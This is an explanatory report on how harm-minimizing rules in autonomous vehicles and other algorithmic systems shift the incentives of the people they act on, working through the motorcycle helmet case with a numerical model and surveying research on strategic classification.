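# How harm-minimizing AI policies change the incentives of the people they act upon

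## The helmet case and the terms it needs

A harm-minimizing policy is a decision rule that, in each case, picks the option with the lowest expected harm given what the system can observe. The usual example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so under the policy the car hits that rider. But riders who know about the policy have a new reason to ride without a helmet, and if enough of them do, more riders could die than without the policy. The same problem can arise wherever a system decides whom to harm based on what people have done to protect themselves or others.

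The helmet case is a thought experiment, since no known vehicle checks for helmets when it has to choose what to hit. Commercial robotaxis do operate in several American cities, and *Regulating Robotaxis* (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026) puts the leading company at over 400,000 trips a week.

### Lin's argument

The philosopher Patrick Lin works through the case in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), starting from the claim that avoiding crashes is not enough. Braking can be the wrong move on a wet road or with another car close behind. Handing control back to the human takes too long. Lin cites simulation experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, while a typical accident leaves one or two seconds. And some crashes will happen whatever the car does, for instance when a pedestrian darts into the road. The software therefore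 needs a way to choose among crashes. Lin calls this crash optimization, and defines it as choosing the course of action likely to lead to the least harm. Programmers would implement it with a cost function, an algorithm that assigns an expected cost to each available option and selects the option with the lowest.

This kind of cost function has to compare the things the car might hit. If it is meant to protect people outside the car, it should favour a collision with a heavy vehicle over a light one. If the car can also recognize models, it should favour a Volvo SUV, with its reputation for safety, over a Ford Pinto, which was prone to exploding on impact. Over many crashes, this policy would systematically select Volvos. Lin calls this targeting, which means choosing who bears a harm by their observable features. He intends the military association. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*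 quotes a 2014 piece in which he likened such software to the targeting algorithms of weapons systems. Lin remarks that the Volvo owners have done nothing to deserve the burden. They may have cared about safety or needed room for a large family.

In the motorcycle case, a car must hit one of two riders, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The choice hardly affects the car or its occupants, but the rider without a helmet would probably not survive, so it seems reasonable to program the car to swerve into the other. Lin objects that this penalizes people for a responsible decision and may encourage some of them to stop wearing helmets. Sales of Volvos and Mercedes might fall for the same reason, as buyers try to avoid becoming preferred targets.

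That objection combines a complaint about fairness with a prediction about behaviour. Shifting harm onto the careful rider might be unfair even if no rider ever changed a habit, and whether it is unfair is an ethical question. The prediction could turn out false, and how much it matters depends on how many riders change their behaviour and by how much.

The transportation researcher Noah Goodall had already raised the problem in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014). He pointed out that a car minimizing the cost of damage would hit the helmeted rider, who is less likely to suffer expensive brain injury, and counted this among the unfair outcomes of such a rule. The lawyer Jeffrey Gurney, in *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), credits both Goodall and Lin and adds figures from American road-safety agencies. Helmets cut a rider's risk of death by at least 22 percent and of brain injury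 by at least 41 percent. At the time, only nineteen states and the District of Columbia required every motorcyclist to wear one. About 86 percent of riders wore helmets where the law required them, compared with 55 percent where it did not.

Lin's prediction is mostly about the 55 percent. They wear a helmet because they think it is worth wearing, and a policy that makes it less worth wearing directly affects that judgment. The policy's gain in any single crash is also limited, because a helmet that lowers the risk of death by a fifth or a third still leaves its wearer in serious danger when a car hits them.

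Gurney's version of the safer-car case is more complicated than Lin's. An autonomous vehicle with failed brakes must hit either a 2015 Mercedes E-Class sedan or a 2011 Jeep Liberty, each carrying only a driver. The Mercedes held the top award of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that crash-tests cars. The Jeep had no award, and the institute's side-impact test suggested that its driver would probably suffer broken ribs or internal injuries. A rule based on safety ratings would therefore hit the Mercedes. But the Jeep is the larger type of vehicle, and the institute warns that a small car with an award does not necessarily protect people better than a large car without one. A rule based on size would hit the Jeep, as would one based on repair bills, while a rule that favours the autonomous vehicle's own occupants would hit the Mercedes. Each of these rules could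 be described as limiting damage. The designers' choice of what to measure therefore determines which purchase the policy penalizes, and a car buyer who wanted to respond would first have to find out what they chose.

Lin answers the expected complaint that such scenarios are outlandish by comparing them to experiments that sent spiders into space to see how weightlessness affects their webs. It would miss the point to object that no spiders live there. This seems right as a defence of the ethics, because an artificial case can isolate a principle, but it gives less support to the prediction. If a rider will almost never be one of two possible targets, the policy barely changes what a helmet is worth, and a sensible rider would ignore it. Unlike the fairness complaint, the incentive depends heavily on how rare these cases are, so it needs its own calculation.

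There is little direct evidence of how riders would respond. In an essay for Zócalo Public Square, one motorcyclist wrote that they might stop wearing a helmet if they learned that cars were programmed to hit riders who wore one. This is one person's guess about a policy that does not exist.

### Deciding by things that people can change

The general form of the helmet case has three parts. A system observes a precaution, meaning a burdensome step a person takes to lower the chance or severity of harm. The system bases its decision partly on what it observes. The person can also change the precaution. Without the third part, the incentive disappears, though other objections may remain. Lin's chapter opens with a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. Lin rejects a rule that would spare the girl because it would discriminate by age, but the rule would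 not create this incentive because people cannot change their age.

People also need some idea of what the rule is. A manufacturer could try to keep it secret, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give two reasons why secrecy is generally a weak protection: information about a rule leaks out as people watch the decisions it produces, and until it does, insiders have an advantage over everyone else. The leak might be slow for crashes, since there would be few decisions to watch. It would be much faster for a rule that a public office applied thousands of times a year.

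Economists call situations like this leader-follower games, or Stackelberg games. The leader first sets a rule, and the followers learn it and then decide what to do. In the helmet case, the leader is whoever sets the policy, a manufacturer or a regulator, and the followers are the riders. A follower's best response is the behaviour that serves them best under that rule. A rider deciding whether to wear a helmet weighs its price, heat and bother against the protection it gives. Under the targeting policy, wearing one also raises the chance that the car hits them rather than someone else. Riders who only slightly preferred wearing a helmet may stop, while those for whom its benefits far outweighed its drawbacks will keep wearing one.

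A leader who thinks ahead compares rules by the harm they lead to after the followers have responded. A harm-minimizing policy instead compares options one crash at a time, taking the riders as they are. The car can't change who put on a helmet that morning, so the policy makes no mistake within the crash, and checking its decisions case by case would never reveal one. Any loss would come earlier and be spread over people who were never in a crash with that car.

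The usual terms for the two points of view are *ex post*, after the facts of the case are fixed, and *ex ante*, before anyone has acted. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a working paper from the Munich research network CESifo, applies them to a different response, in which the followers decide not to buy a self-driving car. Most people say they approve of self-driving cars that minimize total harm, but they would adopt only a car that puts its passengers first. Since self-driving cars have fewer accidents to begin with, a rule that is best *ex post* can reduce safety *ex ante* by discouraging people from buying them. No one's precautions need to change for this to happen.

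Treating people as best responders is an idealization. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume throughout that people behave rationally and optimally, and they leave behavioural biases to later work. Real riders may never hear of the rule, may misjudge it, or may wear a helmet out of habit. The assumption is still useful for a first look at a policy because it shows the direction of the incentive, though not how far people will follow it.

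### Targeting and risk compensation

A policy can weaken people's reasons for taking care in two ways. Under targeting, a precaution attracts harm, as a helmet does when cars aim for riders who wear one. Under risk compensation, people take more risk because they are, or feel, better protected. For example, if cars became much better at braking for motorcycles, whether or not the riders wore helmets, riders would be hit less often and a helmet would prevent fewer injuries, so a rider might leave it off or ride faster. This change would reduce the benefit of being careful without shifting harm toward careful riders.

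One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the system cannot detect the precaution. If cars could not detect helmets, they could not target riders who wear them, and the incentive from targeting would disappear. Risk compensation would continue, since better brakes protect riders whether or not the car can detect their helmets. A designer can therefore end targeting, but not risk compensation, by leaving the precaution out of the system's decisions. Some choices in individual crashes would then be more harmful.

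The two also differ in who bears the harm. A rider who takes off a helmet to escape targeting shifts the danger to the next rider who still wears one. If both leave their helmets off, the car can't tell them apart, so neither has an advantage over the other and both are unprotected. Risk compensation can be less harmful. The extra protection is often real, and the person who takes more risk gives up part of it for something they want, such as speed or comfort. Injuries may then fall by less than the engineers had hoped while the person is still better off overall, at least where the added risk is their own.

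### Moral hazard and perverse incentives

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the resulting loss. Insurance is the standard example. Kleinberg and Raghavan explain that the insured person has less to lose and may act more recklessly, while the insurer can see only whether they file a claim, not how carefully they behave. Some writers treat moral hazard as another name for risk compensation, as *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* (Yom-Tov and Cherlow, 2020) does in passing, but the two differ. A rider who goes faster because a good helmet reduces the harm from a fall is compensating for protection, and if only the rider gets hurt, no one else bears the loss. Theft insurance doesn't make theft less likely or less damaging, so a driver who stops locking the car because of it is relying on someone else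 to pay.

By contrast, the term "perverse incentive" describes a policy's result, whatever mechanism produced it. The philosophers Misselhorn and Loh, writing about autonomous driving, define it as a feature of an action, technology or social policy that invites behaviour which negates the primary goal of those who introduced it. The policy has to be directly self-defeating, so that its goal is, in a phrase they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, "worse achieved". An unwelcome side effect to be weighed against the policy's benefits does not qualify.

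Misselhorn and Loh distinguish three phases of adverse incentives, which they also describe as quantitative levels. Only the last crosses the threshold to a perverse incentive. Suppose a targeting policy would save ten riders a year if nobody changed their behaviour. If some riders give up their helmets and three of them die as a result, the incentive is adverse, but the policy still saves seven lives. If ten die, the policy has no net benefit. If fifteen die, the policy causes five more deaths than it prevents, and the incentive is perverse. Riders become less careful in all three cases, so showing that a policy gives people a reason to be less careful does not show that it defeats itself. Discussions of the helmet case often conflate the two.

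Whether an incentive is perverse depends on the goal. A manufacturer's own aim might be sales, which a policy that caused deaths could still serve. Misselhorn and Loh answer that manufacturers and the other parties who bring automated vehicles onto the road form a network with a shared responsibility, and that the network's primary goal is traffic safety, whatever else its members want. Lim and Taeihagh use the term differently in *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019). Their perverse incentives include commercial pressures on manufacturers, which might lead them to treat the passengers of privately owned vehicles differently from those of publicly owned ones. Those pressures affect the people who write the rule, whereas the helmet case concerns the people the rule acts upon.

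### Three other cases

A pedestrian waits at the kerb because stepping out in front of a car is dangerous. If the car always yields, waiting adds almost no safety and still takes time. The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball told The Register (2016) that pedestrians would find it worthwhile to insist on their right of way once self-driving cars were common enough. Stepping out more because the car makes it safer is risk compensation. The car observes the pedestrian, but it doesn't direct harm toward those who wait. There is some moral hazard too, because the pedestrian saves time and the people in the car lose it. Millard-Ball expected slower cars and streets that were more pleasant to walk in. Passengers would be delayed, but safety wouldn't suffer as long as the cars stopped. The incentive could become perverse if people also stepped out on streets where human drivers don't stop.

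Kleinberg and Raghavan take their example of a child-welfare risk score from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. The score counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that this could lead families to avoid such help for fear of being labelled high risk, though she is describing a possible effect, not a measured one. The case belongs with targeting because accepting aid protects a child but also raises the family's risk score. The reasoning behind the rule is nearly the reverse of the helmet rule's, however. A car aims for the person wearing a helmet because that person can better withstand the blow, whereas the score treats past aid as a sign that the family is more dangerous. Leaving those features out would remove the incentive to avoid aid, along with whatever they contribute to prediction. The incentive would be perverse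 if going without food or housing support harmed children more than the score helped them by uncovering abuse.

Yom-Tov and Cherlow discuss using search-engine queries to screen people for illnesses such as diabetes and several cancers. They worry that people who know about the screening will assume it is monitoring their health and put off seeing a doctor, even when they think they should go. The risk looks greatest with a service that people sign up for, since they would expect it to warn them. The screening doesn't single out people who take care of their health, so this is risk compensation, and mostly not moral hazard, because the patient is the one who stays ill. Unlike in the case of the yielding car, the protection may be imaginary. Only about 16 percent of users searched for their symptoms before they received a diagnosis, and the system can hardly detect an illness that a person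 never asks about. Yom-Tov and Cherlow raise the delay in seeing a doctor as a possibility, with no data on whether it has happened. They suggest that such a service warn users when it expects to be unable to screen them, which would take away no real protection.

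## A worked model of the helmet case

Whether the targeting policy defeats itself depends on how many lives it saves in forced choices and how many are lost because it makes helmets less attractive. The model in this section is a small illustration with round numbers, made for this report to compare the two and show which facts affect the answer. *Autonomous Vehicles* applies game theory to the related question of who will adopt such cars. This model assumes the cars are already on the road and riders decide only whether to wear a helmet.

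### The set-up

Each rider has p ordinary crashes and q forced-choice encounters a year. In a forced-choice encounter, a self-driving car must hit either that rider or another one. These encounters are rare, so q is much smaller than p. A share h of riders wear helmets, and the two riders in each encounter are paired at random. A crash kills a helmeted rider with probability dH and a bareheaded rider with the higher probability dN.

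In a mixed pair, only one rider wears a helmet, and the car hits that rider with probability r. A car that ignores helmets is equally likely to hit either rider, so r = 1/2. A car that follows the harm-minimizing policy always hits the helmeted rider, so r = 1. If both riders wear helmets, or neither does, both kinds of car hit each rider with probability 1/2.

Suppose first that nobody changes their habits when r goes from 1/2 to 1. Each encounter involves two riders, so there are q/2 encounters per rider, and a fraction 2h(1 − h) of them are mixed. In half of the mixed ones the coin would have picked the bareheaded rider. The policy redirects the car to the helmeted rider, which lowers the chance of a death by dN − dH. The yearly saving per rider is

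(q/2) · h(1 − h)(dN − dH).

The policy also changes what a helmet is worth to its wearer, measured as the cut in the wearer's yearly chance of death. Ordinary crashes contribute p(dN − dH) to that value, as before. In forced choices, a bareheaded rider who meets a helmeted one used to face an even chance of a collision and now faces none. A helmeted rider who meets a bareheaded one used to face an even chance and now faces a certainty. Together these changes lower the helmet's value by

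(q/2) · [h·dN + (1 − h)·dH].

Some riders will then leave their helmets at home. Each of them goes through p ordinary crashes a year bareheaded, which adds p(dN − dH) expected deaths. (Their choice affects forced encounters too, but that effect is smaller by a factor of roughly q/p, and the model ignores it.) The policy's saving is gone once the share of riders wearing helmets has fallen by

(q/2p) · h(1 − h).

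An elasticity expresses this as a strength of response: the percentage fall in helmet use divided by the percentage fall in the helmet's value. The break-even elasticity, at which gain and loss cancel, is

(1 − h)(dN − dH) / [h·dN + (1 − h)·dH].

Neither p nor q appears in this threshold. In Misselhorn and Loh's terms, a response weaker than the threshold leaves the incentive merely adverse, and a stronger one makes it perverse.

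### Putting in numbers

The usual American figure is that helmets cut a rider's risk of dying in a crash by 37 percent. It comes from *Motorcycle Helmet Effectiveness Revisited* (Deutermann, 2004), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rated the cars in Gurney's example, still uses it in *Fatality Facts 2024 Motorcycles and ATVs*.

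Deutermann looked at crashes from 1993 to 2002 in which a motorcycle carried two people and at least one of them died, and compared rider deaths with passenger deaths. When neither wore a helmet, 1,107 riders and 1,027 passengers died. When only the rider wore one, 71 riders and 85 passengers died, so the ratio of rider deaths to passenger deaths was 23 percent lower. The same comparison among motorcycles whose passengers wore helmets gives a 52 percent reduction, and the average of the two estimates is 37 percent. The estimates are far apart, partly because few motorcycles carry one person with a helmet and one without, so the 37 percent figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

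With h = 0.7 and a 37 percent cut in deaths, the break-even elasticity is 0.111/0.889, or about 0.125. If a helmet lost 8 percent of its safety value, a 1 percent drop in the number of wearers would cancel the policy's gain.

If forced choices are a thousandth as common as ordinary crashes, the policy lowers a helmet's value by about 0.12 percent. A fall in helmet use of about 0.01 percentage points, or one rider in ten thousand, then cancels the saving.

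NHTSA's *Motorcycles* (2026) reports 938 people injured and 67 killed per 100,000 registered motorcycles in 2024. If we treat those casualties as the ordinary crashes and assume one rider per motorcycle, p is about one in a hundred and dN is about 9 percent. With 9.26 million registered motorcycles, there would be about 47 forced choices a year nationwide, about 20 of them between a helmeted and a bareheaded rider. The policy would save roughly one life every three years, but that gain would be cancelled if about 970 riders gave up their helmets.

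Whether the elasticity is likely to exceed 0.125 depends on how many riders are close to indifferent about wearing a helmet. Suppose the bother of wearing one, measured in the same units as its safety value, were spread evenly across riders from zero to some maximum. Helmet use would then be proportional to the helmet's value and the elasticity would be 1, so the policy would cause eight deaths for every one it prevented. If instead most riders would either always wear a helmet or never wear one voluntarily, the elasticity could be close to zero.

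### What the answer depends on

The formula for the break-even elasticity simplifies to x/(1 − x), where x is the share of riders without helmets multiplied by the fraction of deaths a helmet prevents. The break-even elasticity therefore depends only on that product.

Estimates of the second factor vary. The agency's older figure, from crashes in the 1980s, was 29 percent. A 2008 meta-analysis cited by the Washington Traffic Safety Commission put it at 42 percent. The effect may be larger for bicycle helmets. The review *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* includes one meta-analysis with an odds ratio for death of 0.27, roughly a 73 percent cut, though with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.71.

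| Deaths prevented by a helmet | 30% wear one | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 37% | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 42% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 73% | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

*Break-even elasticity. A stronger response than this makes the policy cost more lives than it saves.*

The policy is most fragile where nearly everyone wears a helmet. Few forced choices there involve one rider with a helmet and one without, so the policy prevents little harm. A rider who goes bareheaded will almost always be paired with someone wearing a helmet, and so will be spared in nearly every forced choice. Better helmets increase the harm avoided by hitting the helmeted rider, so more riders can give up their helmets before the policy does net harm.

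American helmet use is a little above the 70 percent in the example. According to NHTSA, 73.8 percent of motorcyclists wore a helmet that met the federal standard in 2023, the latest year with data. That lowers the break-even elasticity to about 0.11. Helmet use was 82.7 percent in states that require every motorcyclist to wear a helmet and 65.9 percent in the others, which gives break-even elasticities of 0.07 and 0.14.

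The model assumes that forced-choice crashes resemble ordinary ones. If they are deadlier by the same factor for both riders, the factor cancels, just as q does. But a difference in how well helmets work would change the result, because the break-even elasticity depends on the helmet's effect in forced-choice crashes, not in ordinary ones. A car that swerves into a rider at speed may well cause fatal chest or abdominal injuries, which a helmet does not prevent. If helmets cut deaths in such crashes by only 20 percent, the break-even elasticity at 70 percent use would be about 0.06.

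### Rarity

The helmet case is so rare that only one life every three years is at stake, even on a guess about frequency that is probably too high. But rarity shrinks the policy's gain and loss in the same proportion. If forced choices were a hundred times rarer, the policy would save a hundredth as many lives, and a hundredth as many discarded helmets would cancel that gain. The rarity of the case therefore justifies spending little time on it, but gives little reason to think the policy does more good than harm.

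Rarity does settle a different question, which is whether a sensible rider should take the helmet off. Inside a forced-choice encounter, the helmet is a liability under the policy. With 70 percent of riders wearing one, the car hits a helmeted rider in 65 percent of their encounters and a bareheaded rider in 15 percent of theirs, so the helmeted rider is about 2.7 times as likely to die in the encounter. Ordinary crashes easily outweigh this. For the helmet to lose all of its safety value, forced choices would have to be about 1.4 times as common as ordinary crashes. (With helmets that prevented only 29 percent of deaths, the two would need to be about equally common.)

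Lin's prediction should therefore come true only among riders who were already nearly indifferent about wearing a helmet. A rider who values the protection but stops wearing one to avoid being a target has made a dangerous mistake.

### The rule that hits the bareheaded rider

Both the direct saving and the fall in a helmet's value are proportional to r − 1/2, so moving r halfway from the coin flip to 1 produces half the gain and half the loss. Moving r from the coin flip towards 0 reverses both effects, so more people die in forced choices and helmets become more worth wearing. People who object to targeting on incentive grounds may not want this consequence of the model.

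The best value of r is therefore at one end of its range or the other. If the elasticity is below break-even, the car should always hit the helmeted rider. If it is above break-even, the car should always hit the rider without a helmet (r = 0), although a coin flip would still be better than always hitting the helmeted rider. A coin flip is as good as the alternatives only if the elasticity is exactly at break-even. In the example with an elasticity of 1, a car that always hit the bareheaded rider would cause one extra death in forced choices for every eight it prevented by encouraging helmets.

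Lin considers the rule of hitting the bareheaded rider for a different reason. He expects some readers to say that this rider has been reckless and so deserves the harm more. The incentive argument supports the same rule without any claim about who deserves harm, so it would apply even if the rider had a blameless reason for not wearing a helmet. There are moral objections to hitting careless people, but they can't be derived from the model.

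The argument against the coin flip assumes that riders put helmets on as readily as they take them off. They may not, because leaving a helmet at home is free, whereas someone who has never owned one has to buy it. If the response to a loss of value is stronger than break-even and the response to a gain is weaker, r = 1/2 does better than both extremes. How plausible that is depends partly on whether riders who go without a helmet already own one. *Rates of motorcycle helmet use and reasons for non-use* reports a survey in Luang Prabang, Laos, in which 79 of 91 drivers without a helmet on said they owned one, so the price of a helmet was not what kept those drivers from wearing one.

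### Can the car see the helmet?

The model assumes that the car correctly identifies who is protected, but random errors do not matter much. If the car misjudges one mixed pair in ten, r is 0.9 instead of 1. Gain and loss then both fall by a fifth, so the break-even elasticity does not change.

Helmets that look protective but aren't are a bigger problem. According to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets*, 11.6 percent of American riders wear a helmet that fails the federal standard in states that require everyone to wear one, compared with 6.0 percent elsewhere. IIHS figures show that 94 percent of riders in the first group of states and 72 percent in the second wear some kind of helmet, so about one worn helmet in eight is substandard in the first group and one in twelve in the second. A car that swerves towards a rider in a substandard helmet may not reduce the harm at all.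 These helmets therefore reduce the policy's benefit without removing the incentive to ride bareheaded.

The problem would be worse under the opposite rule, where cars hit the bareheaded rider, because a cheap shell that merely looks like a helmet would be enough to avoid being hit. Riders already do something similar to satisfy the police. The interview study *Motorcyclists' reactions to safety helmet law*, which drew mostly on men who rarely or never used a helmet, found some who faked wearing one and others who wore whatever was cheap or convenient. In the model, every additional helmet counts in favor of r = 0, but only helmets that work should count.

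### Do riders know the rule?

A rider who has never heard of the policy cannot respond to it, so ignorance helps preserve the policy's gain. If one rider in ten knows about the policy, the informed riders must respond ten times as strongly to cancel the gain, so the break-even elasticity among them rises from 0.125 to 1.25.

Most people probably wouldn't know how the cars were programmed. The motorcyclist writing for Zócalo Public Square doubted that they would find out, and suggested plain-language descriptions in the owner's manual or a consent screen before the first ride, but conceded that most people scroll to the end and click to agree. Even if car owners read the manual carefully, the incentive acts on motorcyclists riding past, who wouldn't receive it.

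Riders would also learn little from experience, because there would be only 20 informative crashes a year among thousands of others. They would have to hear about the policy from a news story, a regulator's announcement or each other. Organizations that campaign against helmet laws could publicize it, and some already tell members that helmets are ineffective and cause neck injuries. But only about 6 percent of the 503 American motorcyclists surveyed in *The Antecedents of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation Enhancing Behavior* (Lee and Outlaw, 2016) belonged to ABATE, the best known of these organizations.

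The essay in Zócalo Public Square argues that consumers have a right to know how their cars are programmed, and regulators may well agree. A manufacturer that defends the policy on the grounds that people won't know about it would have to hope that such disclosure fails.

### Would anyone notice?

On the numbers above, wearing a helmet lowers a rider's chance of death by about one in 3,000 a year, and the policy reduces that benefit by about one in 2.5 million. No rider could detect a change of that size, and few would care if told about it. This supports a stronger version of the rarity objection. The arithmetic version fails because q cancels, but the cancellation assumes that people respond in proportion to any change, however small. If they ignore changes below some threshold, and forced choices are rare enough to stay below it, nobody takes off a helmet and the policy keeps its whole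 gain. By the same reasoning, the rule that hits bareheaded riders would persuade no one to wear a helmet and would only cause more deaths.

But only one rider in ten thousand has to change. Riders vary widely in how willing they are to wear a helmet, so a nudge that has no effect on almost all of them could still sway a few who were already about to stop wearing one.

People may also react to the story rather than the probability. "Self-driving cars aim for riders in helmets" is easy to remember but doesn't convey how seldom it would happen. If the riders who know the rule think forced choices are ten times as common as they are, they will overestimate the fall in the helmet's value tenfold, and the break-even elasticity drops to 0.0125. If only a tenth of riders know the rule and they overestimate the danger tenfold, the two effects cancel and the threshold is 0.125 again.

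The rarer forced choices are, the easier it is to overestimate how often they occur. A rider's guess that one crash in a hundred involves a forced choice would be too high by a factor of ten if the true rate were one in a thousand, and by a factor of a thousand if it were one in a hundred thousand. At the lower rate, the policy's gain is so small that almost any reaction from riders would cancel it.

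### Is safety why people wear helmets?

If riders wear helmets for other reasons, a small change in how well helmets protect them will make little difference. The law is clearly one of those reasons, and the cars do not affect a rider's fear of being fined. After Kentucky and Louisiana repealed their helmet laws, use fell from 96 to 56 percent in Kentucky and from about 100 to 52 percent in Louisiana, according to an evaluation Deutermann cites. In Lee and Outlaw's survey, living in a state that requires helmets for everyone was the best single predictor of wearing one, associated with helmet use 15 to 24 percentage points higher.

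Most riders who go without a helmet believe that helmets work. Among those in the survey who did not always wear one, 77 percent thought helmets were effective in preventing death, compared with 90 percent of those who always did. They complained more about other things, such as obscured vision, which 47 percent mentioned. The drivers in Luang Prabang gave similar answers. About half of those who owned a helmet but were riding without it disliked how it felt or looked, and only around 6 percent called helmets unnecessary for safety.

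These answers suggest a low elasticity but don't prove one, because a rider who cares mainly about comfort can still be so nearly undecided about wearing a helmet that safety settles the choice. Safety does seem to have some influence. Grimm and Treibich (2016), in *Why do some motorbike riders wear a helmet and others don't?*, found that drivers in Delhi who were more aware of road risks were more likely to wear a helmet.

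Treibich (2015), in *Your Money or Your Life!*, asked 902 motorbike users in the same city how likely they thought an injury was if they rode without a helmet, and what treatment would cost. In a simulation based on their answers, doubling the expected cost from 2,400 to 5,000 rupees raised helmet use on long trips by half a percentage point, from a base of about 78 percent. It had no effect on short trips, where the expected fine mattered more. That is an elasticity of roughly 0.01, less than a tenth of the break-even figure. The underlying estimate is imprecise, but even two standard errors above it, the elasticity would be only about 0.03. Women responded much more than men.

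The figure is uncertain because medical bills are a rough proxy for the risk of death, the riders reported their own helmet use, and the relationship is only a correlation. If the figure is about right and riders judge the danger correctly, the policy of hitting the helmeted rider would keep about nine tenths of its gain. The policy would lose the entire gain if riders believed forced choices were about twelve times as common as they are.

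## Strategic classification: how people respond to a known decision rule

The helmet model covers one precaution and one rule. Strategic classification is the general study of decision rules applied to people who know the rule and can, with some effort or expense, change their observable features, such as exam marks, bank balances or the wording of an email. Most of this work comes from computer scientists who worry about people making themselves look better than they are. A rider who takes off a helmet isn't doing that, so the theory needs some changes to fit this case.

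### The basic game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible set of features x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant knows f and can change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and so picks the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Both players know the cost function. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a person the rule would reject moves only if some accepted x′ costs less than 2 to reach, and then goes to the one with the lowest cost. A person the rule already accepts does not move. Jury succeeds whenever the decision on x′ matches the true label of the original x.

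"Strategic Classification" opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used that number to select pupils, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

Suppose that households own between 0 and 200 books, spread evenly, and that the school should admit children from homes with at least 100. A book costs $5 and a place is worth $200 to the parents, so a family will buy up to 40 books to get in. If the school sets its threshold at 100, every family that started with more than 60 books gets in, and the school wrongly admits a fifth of all applicants. If it sets the threshold at 140, families that started below 100 don't buy any, those that started above it buy whatever they still need, and every decision is correct. The school therefore does best by publishing a higher threshold than it would use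 if nobody responded.

The correction works because every family faces the same prices. If a place were worth $400 to half the parents, they would buy up to 80 books, and no single threshold would be right for both groups.

Hardt and colleagues get their main result for what they call separable costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

A cost is separable when it depends only on the gap between a value c₂ attached to the destination and another value attached to the starting point. Books fit this form, since a family pays for the extra ones and can throw books away for free. With separable costs, a threshold on c₂ is optimal for Jury. Anyone who moves goes to the accepted point with the lowest c₂, so Jury loses nothing by also accepting every point whose c₂ is at least as high, which turns any rule into a threshold. Jury can then find the best threshold from labelled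 examples by searching along one line, which is fast even when the true classifier would be very hard to learn.

For general costs, even ordinary distances, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the global optimum as intractable and defines a local optimum to study instead. The separable case is simpler because it makes a strong assumption about costs. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that between any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction must be free, and calls this unrealistic.

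The approach seems to work even when the cost function is only approximately right. Hardt and colleagues tested it with such a function on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

### What honest people pay

At a threshold of 140 the school makes no mistakes, but families who started with 100 to 140 books have to buy more to get a place they already deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average cost that a deserving person would have to pay to be accepted. It is zero at a threshold of 100 and $40 per deserving family at 140. A threshold of 120 would wrongly admit a tenth of applicants, half as many as the naive rule, with a burden of $10.

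Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any rule that is more accurate than the naive one after people respond also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any rule worth considering. They think most institutions should choose a rule between these two. They also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that this gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrate this with American credit scores.

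The proof assumes that larger improvements in a person's prospects take more effort, and that worsening them takes none. Milli and colleagues defend this by noting that repaying a loan is harder than going bankrupt. In their model, nobody worsens their own prospects, because the institution never rewards it. However, a self-driving car that spares riders without helmets rewards them for making themselves more vulnerable.

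### Gaming and real change

Buying unread books is gaming because it changes the feature but not the outcome the school cares about. Reading to a child every evening might improve the outcome as well. In Hardt and colleagues' game, such improvement is impossible because the true label depends only on the original features, so every response is an attempt to mislead. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that a rule whose decisions nobody can influence would stop gaming but also give nobody a reason to improve.

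In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several actions. Each action raises one or more features at a known rate. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and wants a rule that leads the person to choose particular actions. The rule must be monotone, meaning that better features never lead to a worse result.

Their example is a teacher who sees a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 to each score (before any diminishing returns). An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score alone. If only the test counts, students will cheat. But if the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. When scores rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds makes studying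 the best choice.

If cheating and copying each added 5 an hour, no choice of weights would work, because a student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same two scores and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce a given pattern of effort exactly when the person cannot swap it for one that does as well on every feature with less effort. Whenever some monotone rule can induce the pattern, a weighted sum of the features can too. The result assumes that people optimize and that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features.

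The model also assumes that people care only about their score. If cars follow a policy of hitting the bareheaded rider, the swap argument implies that no rider would buy a sound helmet when a cheap shell looks the same. But real riders buy sound helmets for protection, a motive the model leaves out.

### Why the difference takes causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator already knows which actions are worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study how hard that knowledge is to get. In their example, a software company notices that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may simply like to contribute, and the company's existing data could look the same either way. If the company rewards contributions, applicants will contribute more in both cases,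 but they will become better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

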